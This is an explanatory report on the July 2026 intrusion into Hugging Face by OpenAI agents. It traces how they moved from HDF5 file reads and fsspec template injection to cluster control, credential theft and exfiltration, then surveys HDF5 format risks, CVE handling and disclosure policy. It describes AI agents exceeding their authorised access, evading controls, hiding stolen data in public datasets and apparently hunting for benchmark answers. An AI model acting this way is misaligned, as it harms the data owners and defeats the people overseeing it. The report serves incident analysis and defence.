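Older versions of fsspec passed some of the text in a dataset's index to Jinja without restrictions. Earlier on July 11, an agent had established that a template in such an index could make a worker run a command, but it had not run one. At 15:31, an agent prepared an index meant to run a command. OpenAI dates the first command on a Hugging Face worker to 16:07, about eleven and a half hours after the first file read.

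fsspec's June release had turned off most template processing by default. OpenAI describes the templates on the workers as unsandboxed, so the workers were probably still using an earlier release. The `datasets` library's limit on fsspec versions may explain why, if the workers used that library.

An agent then wrote a small control program and used the template flaw to install it on workers. The program checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new instructions and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The agents no longer needed a worker to process a new template for each command. By 17:58 they had collected credentials from several workers, and they eventually ran code on 41 workers.

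The table compares these steps by the three conditions for disclosure.

| Step on July 11 (UTC) | Outsider chose the path | What the process could read | How the bytes came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| External raw storage, 04:38 | Yes, in the HDF5 header | Its environment variables and source code | In the first rows |
| HDF5 memory error, 15:04 | No, the bytes came from neighbouring memory | Its own memory | Through the dataset server |
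| fsspec template, 16:07 | Yes, because the outsider's code could open any path | Whatever the worker could reach, including over the network | Through the public interface and through datasets the agents controlled |

After 16:07, hiding the preview would no longer have stopped the disclosure, because the agents could make a worker upload the data itself.

### From a worker to the clusters

Hugging Face runs its services with Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across groups of machines called clusters. A worker is one such program, running on a single machine. Whether an intruder in a worker can get beyond it depends on which credentials the worker can access and what those credentials allow.

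Some credentials gave little access. One agent repeated the template attack on another worker and obtained the temporary credentials of the machine running that worker. OpenAI reports that the agent could use these to look up that machine and its own worker, but that Kubernetes denied its requests for wider lists and for stored secrets.

Other agents found a way around such limits. One of them used a compromised worker to gain root access, which means full control, to the machine it ran on. Shortly before midnight, the agents obtained the secret for a connector, part of a tool that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. noze gives the time as 22:43, somewhat earlier than OpenAI does. The connector led to about 54 Kubernetes destinations. According to noze, its account belonged to an administrators' group because someone had set it up incorrectly.

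OpenAI reported administrator-level access to one connected cluster and the creation of a program with high privileges in another. Hugging Face reported movement into several internal clusters in its own notice. It took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one worker to controlling parts of several clusters.

The agents used this access to collect more credentials, including database passwords and keys for Hugging Face's private network, code repositories and internal messaging. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one stored secret held 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys.

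On July 13 they used the network key to get past restrictions on Hugging Face's source code and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add changes to the main code. This set off the repository's automated tests, which ran a small program that contacted the network. The proposal was closed, and none of its changes entered released software.

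The agents got into the workers through features of HDF5 and fsspec, but those features don't explain the later damage. Even with both enabled, a worker would have exposed much less if it had held no useful credentials and its machine had been unable to reach other systems. The connector's excessive rights had nothing to do with dataset formats.

### Which customer data did the agents reach?

Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two sets of security challenges, and such a connection would fit the agents' search for test answers. The agents also read records of searches people had made through the dataset server. Hugging Face found no other customer content among the material the agents accessed.

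According to OpenAI, one of the files was a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, which an agent encrypted, split into five parts and uploaded to a public dataset. It says another was a private 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account, which an agent downloaded using an access token forged with Hugging Face's signing keys.

OpenAI also describes an agent that copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one, where other people could have read them. Like the ten rows from the model evaluation dataset, these may have come from the five datasets in Hugging Face's count, but OpenAI doesn't name the source of either.

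The intrusion involved the credentials, the internal database and the private code as well as five datasets, a small number for a company that hosts datasets for so many people.

### What Hugging Face found untouched

In its first notice, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (user applications hosted on its site). According to noze's summary of the later timeline, Hugging Face also checked its container images and published packages, and they matched their expected checksums, so users who installed its software in July did not receive an altered version.

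The agents read the dataset server's internal database. Hugging Face found no sign that they had written to it, and its network records showed no bulk extraction. Dubach points out that these findings apply to the machines and logs the company examined. Records of traffic volume can rule out the copying of an entire database more easily than the theft of a few rows.

noze also reports that the review found no unauthorized commits, branches or changes to automated workflows. A commit is a saved change to code, and a branch is a separate line of such changes. Taken literally, this conflicts with OpenAI's account of the modified repository and the draft pull request, whose branch someone later deleted. Dubach's narrower wording resolves most of the conflict: Hugging Face found no unauthorized change that *shipped*. The agents had the power to change code, and used it briefly, but none of their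 changes reached users.

### What it repaired

Hugging Face closed the dataset paths that the agents had used to run code, and The HDF Group reports that Hugging Face also blocked the HDF5 file access. It removed the agents' programs from its clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines, and set stricter rules about which programs may start on the clusters. According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked the workers and other programs there from reaching the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a machine can get temporary credentials.

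Hugging Face had to work out which credentials the agents had stolen before it could replace them. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face identified the rest after it reproduced the agents' encoding. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens.

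Some credentials were exposed to the public as well as to the agents. In *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), the AI security company HiddenLayer describes finding live cloud credentials and a database password with no expiry date in two public repositories. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by outside researchers published in September, reports that Hugging Face confirmed it had revoked all the access keys in July. The researchers found some of the revoked keys still publicly available more than two months after the intrusion.

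Hugging Face also changed how it handles warnings. Several of its security tools had issued warnings during the intrusion, according to noze, but the company had not combined them or raised their priority. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend, and a serious alert now pages an employee within minutes on any day of the week.

### How the accounts changed

In its July 16 notice, Hugging Face described two ways to run code on a worker: a template injection and a "remote-code dataset loader", which would normally mean a loader that runs the publisher's own script. The July 27 timeline does not mention such a loader in its summary of how the agents got in. It lists the HDF5 file read, which disclosed data without running code, followed by the template injection.

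The security company Elastic treats the timeline as a clarification of the notice, which seems the most likely explanation. Hugging Face wrote the notice within days, while it was still investigating, and may have described the configuration-driven loader inaccurately. The `datasets` library had also stopped supporting publishers' scripts a year earlier. Heber (2026) and OpenAI agree with the timeline that the HDF5 step ran no code. But Hugging Face may also have found and closed a separate loader flaw that the agents didn't need, and the notice gives too little technical detail to rule this out.

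The notice mentioned access to "internal datasets" and left open whether the agents had reached customer data. Eleven days later, the company had identified the five customer datasets. The first version of its timeline called their contents challenge solutions, according to an extract skybrian recorded in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. On July 30, Hugging Face replaced this with the more cautious statement that names and files suggested a connection.

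The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. Their whole recovered campaign, which included activity elsewhere, lasted about four and a half days. Hugging Face's replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts 17,613 actions over that longer period. According to noze's daily figures, 7,677 of them (44%) took place on July 11. Many of the actions failed, so the total is a poor measure of how much damage the agents did.

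### Facts that rest on one company's account

Hugging Face had its own server records and some of the agents' logs, while OpenAI could examine the test runs that produced the attacks. Because the companies had different evidence, their agreement on the file read and the template injection is stronger evidence than either account alone, although they also exchanged information during the investigation.

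| Fact | Main source | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| An HDF5 file disclosed the worker's environment | Both companies | Heber agrees, but wrote after Hugging Face's timeline appeared |
| A template ran commands on a worker | Both companies | Heber agrees, with the same limitation |
| The HDF5 memory error exposed nearby memory | OpenAI | None |
| The agents ran code on 41 workers | OpenAI | HiddenLayer's files confirm activity on the clusters, not the number |
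| The agents downloaded four private code repositories | OpenAI | Hugging Face reported access to a small set of repositories |
| The agents reached five customer datasets and no other customer content | Hugging Face | OpenAI describes some of the files, not the full set |
| There were no database writes or bulk extraction | Hugging Face | None |

OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate what its own models had done, which makes its figures for workers and repositories more credible. Hugging Face had an interest in finding that customers were safe. Its findings about which data was untouched may well be right, but they depend on records that outsiders can't examine. Dubach notes that both companies worked with outside security specialists, though these specialists were helping the companies and didn't publish a separate reconstruction.

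Independent evidence is better for the hours after the agents gained control of the workers. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 files from the two public repositories, with upload times from 17:01 on July 11 to 01:38 on July 12. The files include the agents' tools, settings stolen from Hugging Face's clusters, and command output. Swarm traces describes the later recovery of more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code from public web links, and Hugging Face confirmed that these matched what it had found.

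HiddenLayer's files begin almost an hour after the first template command and more than twelve hours after the HDF5 file read. The company found neither step in its data, so its files can't confirm how the agents first got in.

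## How does one unsafe feature reach many tools?

HDF5 has had external raw storage since 1998, but Hugging Face's `datasets` library could not open HDF5 files until September 2025. The library then gained external raw storage without anyone adding it separately, because the software that reads HDF5 files already included the feature.

Many programs use the same library, so they share any unsafe features it has. A file in one format can also contain a file in another, which can bring in the second format's unsafe features. Some services open every upload as soon as it arrives. When each tool has its own path check, its developers can repeat a mistake that others have already fixed.

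### The HDF5 library and the programs above it

Many people read HDF5 files through other software that calls the C library for them. Heber and Pourmal list some examples, including netCDF for climate data, GDAL for maps, ParaView for visualization, and packages for R, Julia and MATLAB. They chose these to show how widely people use HDF5 and did not test whether each one follows external references.

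The table traces the main routes in Python, the usual language for machine learning.

| Software | How it reads HDF5 | Does it follow external references by default? |
|---|---|---|
| HDF5 C library | Directly | Yes |
| h5py | Through the C library | Yes |
| Keras | Through h5py | No, since versions 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |
| pandas | Through PyTables, which uses the C library | Probably only external raw storage and virtual datasets |
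| `datasets` | Through h5py | Probably yes from 4.1.0 to 5.0.0, unclear since |

Like the C library beneath it, h5py follows external links by default. The returned object's `file` property refers to the linked file, so a program can detect that it has reached a different file, but only after the library has opened it. h5py's *Datasets* describes properties that show whether a dataset is virtual or uses external raw storage, but no setting for rejecting such datasets.

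According to Heber and Pourmal, h5py's maintainers thought that checking every dataset was possible but laborious. They couldn't directly enforce a ban on opening other files, because the C library opens them. So they asked the library's developers for a single set of controls covering external raw storage, external links and virtual datasets. Controls in the C library could also protect programs that don't use h5py.

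OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2546* confirms the original Keras flaw with TensorFlow 2.20.0, Keras 3.11.3 and h5py 3.15.1, which it describes as the latest public releases. Even users with all three up to date were exposed. Keras later added its own checks, but these protect only people who open a file with Keras. A script that opens the same file by calling h5py directly still follows the references.

pandas, a library for working with tables, takes a different route. pandas reads HDF5 through PyTables, which has its own way of handling links. PyTables returns a link as a separate object, and a program has to call that object to reach the target. An external link in a stranger's file is therefore unlikely to open another file without the program asking for it. But the C library resolves external raw storage and virtual datasets while it reads the values, after PyTables has found the dataset. pandas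 probably returns those bytes like any others.

For pandas users, pickle is a bigger danger than external references. Pandas' "fixed" format can store Python objects as pickles inside an HDF5 file, and the pandas documentation warns that loading pickled data from untrusted sources can be unsafe. Loading a file that appears to hold an ordinary table could therefore run code.

### How HDF5 reached the `datasets` library

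Before `datasets` had an HDF5 loader, its users had to convert HDF5 files to another format. When someone asked how to do this in the forum thread *Create HF dataset from h5*, the reply suggested reading the file with pandas, passing the table to `datasets`, and filing a request for direct support. With that method, the person who opened the HDF5 file was usually its owner. Anyone who later downloaded the converted dataset received a different format, without the original's external references.

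Version 4.1.0 of Hugging Face's Datasets library added direct support for HDF5, and its release notes say a user can load a repository's HDF5 files with one line of code. The loader turns each field into a column and uses the first dimension for the rows. For example, a file with 1,000 images and 1,000 labels becomes a table with 1,000 rows and two columns. If the labels are in external raw storage, the HDF5 C library fills that column from whichever file the publisher named.

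This moved the risk from the publisher to the recipient. Because the publisher no longer has to convert the file, its external references remain, and the C library looks for the referenced files on the recipient's machine.

According to Hugging Face's release notes, version 4.3.0 added streaming for HDF5 files in October 2025. Streaming means reading a dataset over the network as the program needs it, without downloading all of it first. This should not make external raw storage any safer, because the C library reads the named files with ordinary file operations even if the header that names them came over the network. A path in a streamed dataset would therefore still refer to the machine running the program, not the remote server.

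Some people install the HDF5 reader without choosing to. The Arch Linux package *python-datasets 5.0.0-1* (2026) lists h5py among its dependencies, so someone who installs `datasets` from this package to work with text would normally get h5py and the HDF5 library too.

It is unclear whether the current `datasets` library still follows external references. Heber reports that Hugging Face changed its dataset-processing software after the intrusion, but not whether the change is in the public library or only in the company's service. Hugging Face's *datasets 5.2.0* (2026) dates the release to November 9, so there has been time to publish a fix. Users can test their version with a dataset whose external raw storage points to a harmless text file.

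### Services that open every upload

The intrusion at Hugging Face is the confirmed example of a service that spread the risk by opening files automatically. Such a service opens the same set of formats for all uploads, and a format may be in that set without anyone having considered it specifically. If the service's worker processes use a general loading library, an update to the library can let them open a new kind of file.

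Version 5.0.0 of `datasets` shows how quickly formats can accumulate. NewReleases lists four additions:

- Apache Iceberg, for large collections of tables
- TsFile, for measurements over time
- 3D meshes, which describe the surfaces of objects
- CoNLL, for text with a label on each word

CoNLL files are plain text and cannot refer to other files, but Iceberg metadata has to list the locations of the files that hold a table's rows. Some mesh formats can also refer to separate files for colours and textures. The new loaders are not necessarily unsafe, but their developers have to decide for each format which locations a stranger's file may refer to.

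Hugging Face's repair also did nothing for other companies' services. Any other service that opens uploads with h5py has to make its own change.

### Formats inside other formats

A `.keras` archive contains an HDF5 file, and HDF5 files can refer to other files. Someone who knows this about HDF5 may not realize that it also applies to `.keras` archives, and a scanner that examines only files ending in `.h5` would miss the HDF5 file inside the archive.

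Some other common formats also use HDF5, including netCDF-4, whose files usually end in `.nc`, and MATLAB's version 7.3 format, whose files end in `.mat`. To recognize HDF5, a service therefore has to check a file's contents. Every HDF5 file contains the same eight-byte signature, but not always at the start, since MATLAB puts 512 bytes of its own first. The h5py function `is_hdf5` checks the other permitted positions as well.

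Heber and Pourmal note that netCDF uses a limited set of HDF5's features, but that limit applies only to files written by netCDF software. A stranger can use other software to write an HDF5 file with any feature and give it the extension `.nc`. A program that opens the file with h5py will treat it like any other HDF5 file.

The size of a model file won't reveal an external reference either. *Decoding HDF5*, a study of TensorFlow model files, found that file size grows linearly with the number of weights, and it suggests that an unexpectedly large file may contain hidden data. An external reference makes the file smaller instead, because it moves data out. Moving a list of ten four-byte weights to another file would remove only 40 bytes, and the entry naming that file would replace some of them. Nobody would notice the difference in a model of several megabytes.

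### Path checks that each tool writes for itself

Tools that share no code can still have the same flaw. Label Studio is a program for labelling images and other training data. It can export the finished work in several formats, including COCO, VOC and YOLO, and it includes the image that each task refers to in the export.

In Label Studio before version 1.16.0, a user could create a task whose image path used `..` to point to another file on the server. When someone exported the project, the export included that file (CVE-2025-25295). The attacker needed an account, but labelling projects often involve many people who should not be able to read the server's passwords.

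The mistake was in Label Studio's software development kit, a separate package that other programs can also use. The maintainers fixed the kit in version 1.0.10, and Label Studio 1.16.0 was the first release to require the corrected kit. A script that uses an older copy of the kit to convert labels remains vulnerable, even if the server is up to date.

MLflow keeps records of machine learning experiments and the models they produce. Each model version in its registry has a source, the location of the model's files. Before MLflow 2.2.1, a user who could reach the server could register a version whose source was a directory on the server, then download a file from that directory (CVE-2023-1177).

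As with ONNX, MLflow's maintainers blocked one way of writing a forbidden path while the software still accepted others. A web address can contain a query after a question mark and a fragment after a `#`. An earlier patch looked for `..` in the query but not in the fragment, so people could still read local files by putting the path in the fragment (CVE-2024-2928). MLflow 2.11.3 fixed this. Version 2.12.1 fixed another bypass that used the `#` character (CVE-2024-3848).

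The `datasets` library had its own flaws of this kind. One was the unchecked `file_name` column, which NVD's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) scores at 6.9. OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026) describes another in the code that unpacks archives, which wrote files to predictable locations and followed symbolic links it found there. If several people shared a cache directory, one could put a link at such a location. When another person loaded the dataset, the library would overwrite whatever file the link pointed to.

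The unpacking flaw has a lower score, 4.4, because the attacker must already have access to the machine. OSV's list of affected versions ends at 5.0.0, so later releases probably contain the fix. However, the same entry gives 5.00 as the fixed version. A program seems to have taken that number from the description, which names 5.00 as the last affected version and identifies the fix only by its code change. A tool that relied on the fixed-version field could wrongly report 5.0.0 as safe.

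### A memory error ends with an update

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-26200* (2026), a crafted file can make the HDF5 library write past the end of a block of memory. This can crash the program and might let an attacker run code, although nobody has established whether that works in practice.

The HDF Group fixed the error in HDF5 1.14.4-2, released in 2024, but NVD did not publish the record until February 19, 2026. Programs that updated HDF5 in the meantime no longer had the error by the time most people could have heard of it.

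But each program needs the corrected library, and one machine can hold several copies. Python packages often include their own copy, and Heber and Pourmal warn that this can hide which version a program loads. Updating the system's HDF5 package would not change the copy inside h5py.

The programming language Julia has its own advisories for these copies. Julia users normally get HDF5 through the package HDF5_jll, which contains the compiled C library. The package's version number is the HDF5 version followed by a plus sign and a number that increases when the maintainers rebuild the package.

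JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-352* repeats NVD's description of CVE-2026-26200 and gives the flaw a score of 7.8. It lists every HDF5_jll version before 2.0.0+0 as affected, although HDF5 itself had the fix from 1.14.4-2. This range is probably too wide. *JLSEC-2026-344*, which covers a different flaw, lists affected packages from 1.14.5+0 onwards, so Julia seems to have packaged HDF5 versions that already contained the fix for CVE-2026-26200. Users of those packages may get an unnecessary warning, which is less harmful than a missing one but makes the advisories harder to trust.

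Updating to 2.0.0+0 removes both of these flaws but leaves another. HDF5 records the total size of an array type separately from the number of elements and the size of each one. For ten four-byte elements, the total should be 40 bytes. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1162* explains that a file with inconsistent values can make the library read outside the array. Julia users need HDF5_jll 2.1.0+0 or later for the fix.

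Updating to that version fixes all three errors, but the library can still open other files that a dataset names. Updates won't remove this feature, called external raw storage, unless The HDF Group changes it or its default. A company can also stop using the library. Heber and Pourmal report that Apple once dealt with several HDF5 flaws by removing HDF5 from the affected parts of its software.

Rewriting a reader in another language can avoid errors in the original code, but it doesn't remove the risk of an unsafe feature that the new reader also supports. Pyfive, for example, reads HDF5 files using only Python code, so memory errors in the C library don't affect it. But if the developers of such a reader choose to support external raw storage, their reader will have the same risk.

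The difference also affects automated security checks. Many companies use software that compares the versions of their installed packages with lists of known flaws. This software can flag an HDF5 library too old to include the fix for CVE-2026-26200, but it can't flag external raw storage in the same way, because The HDF Group's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* does not treat documented behaviour as a vulnerability. It can also flag an old version of Keras, which has its own CVE records, but it won't flag a company's private script that reads strangers' files through h5py.

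### How common are dangerous files?

The available counts are mostly of files that can run code. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, scanned a copy of Hugging Face's site for more than three months. They found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 (about one in 7,700) and 9 malicious loading scripts among more than 176,000 datasets (about one in 20,000).

Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, reported much larger numbers in April 2025, with 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models after scanning 1.41 million repositories. The difference probably comes mainly from what each group counted, since a file can contain a suspicious function call without being an attack. Zhao and colleagues' figures are therefore a better guide to how many hostile files people had uploaded, although their scanner could have missed some.

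Kellas and colleagues (2025) report in *PickleBall* that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, a dangerous format, years after safer ones became available. The figure counts all models that used pickle, whether or not anyone had abused it. External references might be just as hard to phase out wherever people depend on them.

None of these figures shows how many hosted files contain external references, and neither does Heber and Pourmal's audit. The HDF Group's *HDF5 beyond the file* warns against treating its number of findings as an estimate of how common the problems are. After the intrusion, The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* asked maintainers whether their software accepts untrusted HDF5 files and whether their work requires external references.

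It is also hard to measure how many installed programs are vulnerable. Download counts, such as those for Keras, can't show how many copies ever open a file from an untrusted source, or whether an outsider could see the results.

Counting the external references in public datasets would help developers choose defaults. If almost no datasets use them, file-reading software could refuse them with little disruption. If many do, refusing them would break legitimate work, and developers would need a way to permit the references people rely on. The count would be less useful for judging the danger to a particular service, since an attacker needs to upload only one file.

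## Whose flaw is it, and how is it reported and patched?

People agree on how an HDF5 file made Hugging Face's service expose its own credentials, but they disagree about which software had the flaw. The answer affects who has to write a fix, whether the flaw gets a CVE record, and whether a company's security tools will warn about it.

### Who should have refused the file?

The HDF Group blames the service. In *Released*, which announced its security audit, the group gives the general rule that whoever gives a process its permissions must decide what a stranger's file may do with them. Hugging Face knew that its workers opened strangers' files and held credentials, while the HDF5 library could not detect either fact.

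The HDF Group also objects to the phrase "HDF5 vulnerability" on practical grounds. A security team that reads it will probably install a newer HDF5 library and consider the problem solved. But the team's worker processes would still follow references to external raw storage and have the same access to passwords as before.

Heber, the group's executive director, wrote on July 31 that "working as designed" doesn't settle the matter. About three weeks later, the group added that it remained responsible for adapting the security model, because a feature it made in 1998 for trusted scientific work now runs in public services that accept files from anyone.

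People who make and maintain HDF5 software, including Heber, argue for a safer default. h5py's maintainers have asked for controls in the C library itself. Heber and Pourmal report that, until those controls exist, the maintainers recommend opening untrusted files in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to anything else. Heber wants HDF5 to offer a mode in which access to outside files is "denied by default when files cross trust boundaries".

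The library can't detect when a file crosses a trust boundary, because a stranger's file looks the same as a colleague's. Developers therefore have to enable the stricter mode in their applications, and a developer who has never heard of external raw storage has no reason to do so. Making the stricter mode the default would protect that developer.

A strict default would also break existing work, at least until people changed their settings, because synchrotron users and climatologists rely on these references. The HDF Group has asked maintainers which protections would help "without breaking valid uses".

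Other libraries have accepted that safer defaults can break old files. NumPy stopped loading pickled objects by default in 2019, PyTorch restricted them in 2025, and fsspec turned off most templates in June 2026. In each case the old behaviour was documented, and users could turn it back on. But those features could run code, which gave the maintainers a stronger reason to break old files than they would have had if the features could only read files.

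### What the Keras records show

The Keras flaws involve the same HDF5 features in a different application, and their handling supports The HDF Group's position on who is responsible. Google issued the first record and named Keras as the affected product, and Keras's maintainers fixed the flaw without any change to HDF5. According to GCVE, the person who found it also recommended that Keras itself refuse external data unless a user set an option such as `allow_external_data=True`.

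Keras's later fixes are evidence for the other side. Keras has experienced maintainers and many users, but it needed three rounds of fixes to refuse three HDF5 features everywhere it opened a file. If HDF5 had refused those features by default, neither the three Keras flaws nor the Hugging Face file read would have existed. Every other application that opens HDF5 files from strangers has to do the same work, usually with fewer people checking it. Most have no CVE record for the problem, but that may only be because nobody has looked.

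The HDF Group is therefore right that Hugging Face had to stop the disclosure in July, since no one else could do it quickly. The Keras records suggest that changing the library is the better way to prevent another one.

### The audit of August 2026

The HDF Group published its *HDF5 Audit Report* on August 31. Heber and Pourmal had circulated a first draft internally on July 4, a week before the intrusion, and accepted evidence up to August 27. The 219-page report covers the library and file format, the command-line tools, plugins, some applications that use HDF5, the supply of software packages, independent readers, and whether old files will still open decades from now.

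Its main conclusion is that "HDF5 input is not necessarily inert data". A file can influence how much memory a program uses, which plugins it loads and which other files it opens, so developers can't treat opening one as just copying numbers into an array.

The authors rate specific events, not HDF5 as a whole. They place each event on a four-step scale for impact and another for exposure, which is how easily and how often it can happen, then look up the combination in a table. The 14 findings fall into these groups:

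| Rating | Findings | Events covered |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | Hugging Face's service returned local files to a stranger |
| High | 4 | Memory errors in older HDF5 releases; Keras running code from `.h5` models; Keras reading local files; TensorFlow loading plugins from an unsafe location |
| Moderate to high | 4 | A memory error in h5dump; private details in a file's metadata; damage when a disk fills up; damage when a program stops suddenly |
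| Moderate | 5 | Files that crash or exhaust a reader; oversized arrays in Keras; archives that need a missing filter; two disagreements about which files are valid |

The Hugging Face and Keras file reads both have a "serious" impact level, but they differ in exposure. Hugging Face's service opened uploads automatically, so its flaw received the highest exposure level and is rated critical. The Keras flaw is rated high because someone has to choose to load the model.

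The critical rating applies to Hugging Face's service as it was in July and to any other service that still works the same way. Heber and Pourmal advise the operator of such a service to stop or isolate it within 24 hours, and before it opens another untrusted file. They don't rate Hugging Face's current service because public evidence doesn't show how well its repair works.

Seven findings are "rated", meaning that the evidence supports the rating, and seven are "provisional", meaning that important facts are still uncertain. All five findings about applications are rated, while the provisional ones all concern HDF5's own library, tools, files or archives. The ratings are therefore firmer for other people's software than for most of The HDF Group's own. This need not reflect bias, since a Keras flaw has a known range of versions, whereas the library's memory errors span many releases and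 nobody has counted their remaining users. Four further observations are unrated for lack of evidence.

The audit isn't independent. Heber runs The HDF Group and leads the project that paid for the work with a US National Science Foundation grant. Pourmal works for another company, Lifeboat. They describe the report as a technical examination that gives no independent assurance, and for most findings they relied on documents without reproducing the problem. They conclude that The HDF Group itself has no immediate action to take, which suits the group. But they also criticize the library for its recurring memory errors and argue that fixing these one at a time won't end them.

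### From a private report to a patched copy

A report of a flaw usually goes through six steps, though their order can vary:

1. The finder tells the maintainers privately.
2. The maintainers reproduce the problem and decide whether it is a flaw and how serious it is. This is called triage.
3. They write a fix and release it.
4. An organization with authority to issue CVE records reserves an identifier and later publishes the record.
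5. The maintainers or a database publish an advisory, which lists the affected versions and any workarounds.
6. People who maintain other packages update the copies they include.

The HDF Group (2025) drafted a policy manual under which maintainers should record when they acknowledged each report and keep a worksheet for the severity score, a list of affected versions, and a test that fails if the flaw returns.

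The steps in reporting and patching a flaw can be far apart, as they were for CVE-2026-1669, the first of the three Keras flaws from 2026. The CVE record credits Giuseppe Massaro with finding it. The dates of the fixed versions come from Keras's release history (Keras, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 18, 2025 | Massaro first shows that the flaw works |
| October 19, 2025 | Massaro confirms it on newer versions and writes a prototype check |
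| January 29, 2026 | Google reserves the identifier |
| January 30 | Keras releases the fix in versions 3.13.2 and 3.12.1 |
| February 11 | Google publishes the CVE record |
| February 18 | GitHub publishes its reviewed advisory |
| July 13 | The flaw's entry in Python's advisory database, as OSV reproduces it |

The fix came 104 days after the first demonstration. In between, Keras released 3.12.0, 3.13.0 and 3.13.1, all with the flaw. The date Massaro told the maintainers is not public, so it is unclear how much of the delay Keras was responsible for.

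The flaw then became public in stages. According to NewReleases, the notes for 3.13.2 listed the ban on external links under a security heading, so anyone who read them on January 30 could work out what earlier versions allowed. A company that relied on CVE records learned of the flaw 12 days later, and one that waited for GitHub's reviewed advisory learned of it after 19 days. The CVE record gives February 5 as the date the flaw became public, but the release notes were already out.

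The record also misstates the affected versions. Its description lists 3.13.1 as affected, but its machine-readable field covers only versions below 3.13.1, so a scanner that relies on that field would report 3.13.1 as safe. Version 3.13.1 was the newest Keras release until the day of the fix, so many people who kept their software up to date would have had it.

Errors like this spread to other lists of flaws. Entry *NIXPKGS-2026-0240* in the list for NixOS, a Linux distribution, repeats the wrong limit. The person who handled the entry also excluded two packages of `tf-keras`, the name under which Keras 2 is still available. The exclusion follows from the original record, which starts at version 3.0.0, but Keras 2 may also be affected.

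The last step can take longest. Red Hat, which sells Linux and related software to companies, lists ten components of its OpenShift AI product as affected in its part of the record, last updated on July 15. Individual users can be slow too. Pepy.tech still counted more downloads of Keras 3.10.0, which has none of the three fixes, than of 3.15.1, which has them all.

### What counts as a flaw

Maintainers decide during triage whether a report describes a flaw at all, and projects draw the line in different places.

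TensorFlow describes models as programs that it executes, so opening a stranger's model is like running a stranger's code. It tells people who need to do so to use a sandbox. PyTorch takes the same view in its *SECURITY.md* for version 2.6.0, and doesn't accept reports about the dangers listed in the file's section on using PyTorch securely as vulnerabilities.

This is reasonable for a file that contains a program, but it is harder to apply to a Keras weights file, which is supposed to contain only numbers. People who load one through TensorFlow may not think of it as code. Keras's maintainers also treated the file reads as flaws.

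Even PyTorch makes exceptions, such as fixing CVE-2025-32434, the flaw in its restricted loading. The ONNX specification limits where a model's weights files may be, so the maintainers likewise treat a way past that limit as a flaw.

These cases suggest that maintainers usually accept a report when the software breaks a limit they have promised, and reject it when they never promised one. That would also explain the HDF5 dispute, since The HDF Group has never promised to keep external raw storage inside a directory. If it adds a mode for untrusted files, it will be making such a promise, and any way around that mode would then be a vulnerability in HDF5.

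In *Formalizing Security Reporting*, The HDF Group sets a target of releasing fixes for the vulnerabilities it accepts within 90 days, or within seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The policy covers the library, the format specification, official plugins and tools such as h5dump. In a 2023 version of its *Security Policy*, Keras describes its maintainers as volunteers and asks people who find vulnerabilities to wait 90 days before making them public.

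The group doesn't count documented behaviour as a vulnerability, so the seven-day deadline didn't apply in July, even though attackers had just used an HDF5 feature against a large company.

The HDF Group can also issue CVE records itself, a status that its *Strengthening Safety, Security, and Privacy in the HDF5 Ecosystem* describes as new in April 2026. This should make records about HDF5 more accurate, because the people who write them know the code. But the organization with the most to lose from a record about external raw storage also gets the first say in whether to issue one. This is common in the CVE system, and Google was in the same position when it issued the first record for Keras.

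### Who pays for reports?

Several companies pay people who find flaws, and at least two of them have handled flaws involving HDF5 in machine learning software.

huntr is a platform set up to pay for reports about such software. OSV lists it as the issuer of CVE-2026-12480, the Keras flaw involving virtual datasets, and the CVE record appeared on July 1, 2026. huntr was therefore still processing reports about model files last summer, though issuing a record doesn't prove that it paid the finder.

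The Zero Day Initiative, which belongs to the security company Trend Micro, buys reports of security flaws from independent researchers. Heber and Pourmal cite its 2026 advisory on a flaw that made TensorFlow load HDF5 plugins from an unsafe location. TensorFlow's developers had responded to the flaw in 2025 by turning off HDF5 plugins.

PyTorch's policy links to reward guidelines on a site run by Meta, the company that created PyTorch. The HDF Group's announcement gives deadlines and ways to report but doesn't mention payment.

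Finding the right programme to report a flaw to can be difficult. In 2025 someone discovered that Keras ignored safe mode when it loaded older `.h5` models. They first approached Google's reward programme for open-source software, which recommended contacting the Keras team directly. According to the advisory at GCVE, they then wrote to the address in Keras's security policy and got no reply.

HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes a Keras model that could run code in safe mode because its weights were in NumPy's `.npz` format and contained a pickle. HiddenLayer reported the flaw to Keras on July 30, and Keras acknowledged the report on August 1. The maintainers produced a fix but later stopped replying, and HiddenLayer published its findings on October 17, 79 days after reporting the flaw.

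`.npz` files have no external references, so the advisory for CVE-2026-1669 suggests the format as a safer one. But a Keras version without the fix for HiddenLayer's flaw could run code from an `.npz` file, which is worse than reading a file.

Payment probably influences which flaws people look for. A new patch is attractive to search because the finder can compare the code before and after it and needs only one case that the maintainers missed. Keras therefore gets its fixes checked for free, but a private script that opens files with h5py benefits little because no programme pays for flaws in it.

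### Why the same flaw has several scores

Four organizations have scored the severity of CVE-2026-1669, and their scores don't agree. All four used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard formula behind most severity scores.

| Scorer | CVSS version | Does a user have to act? | Effect on integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
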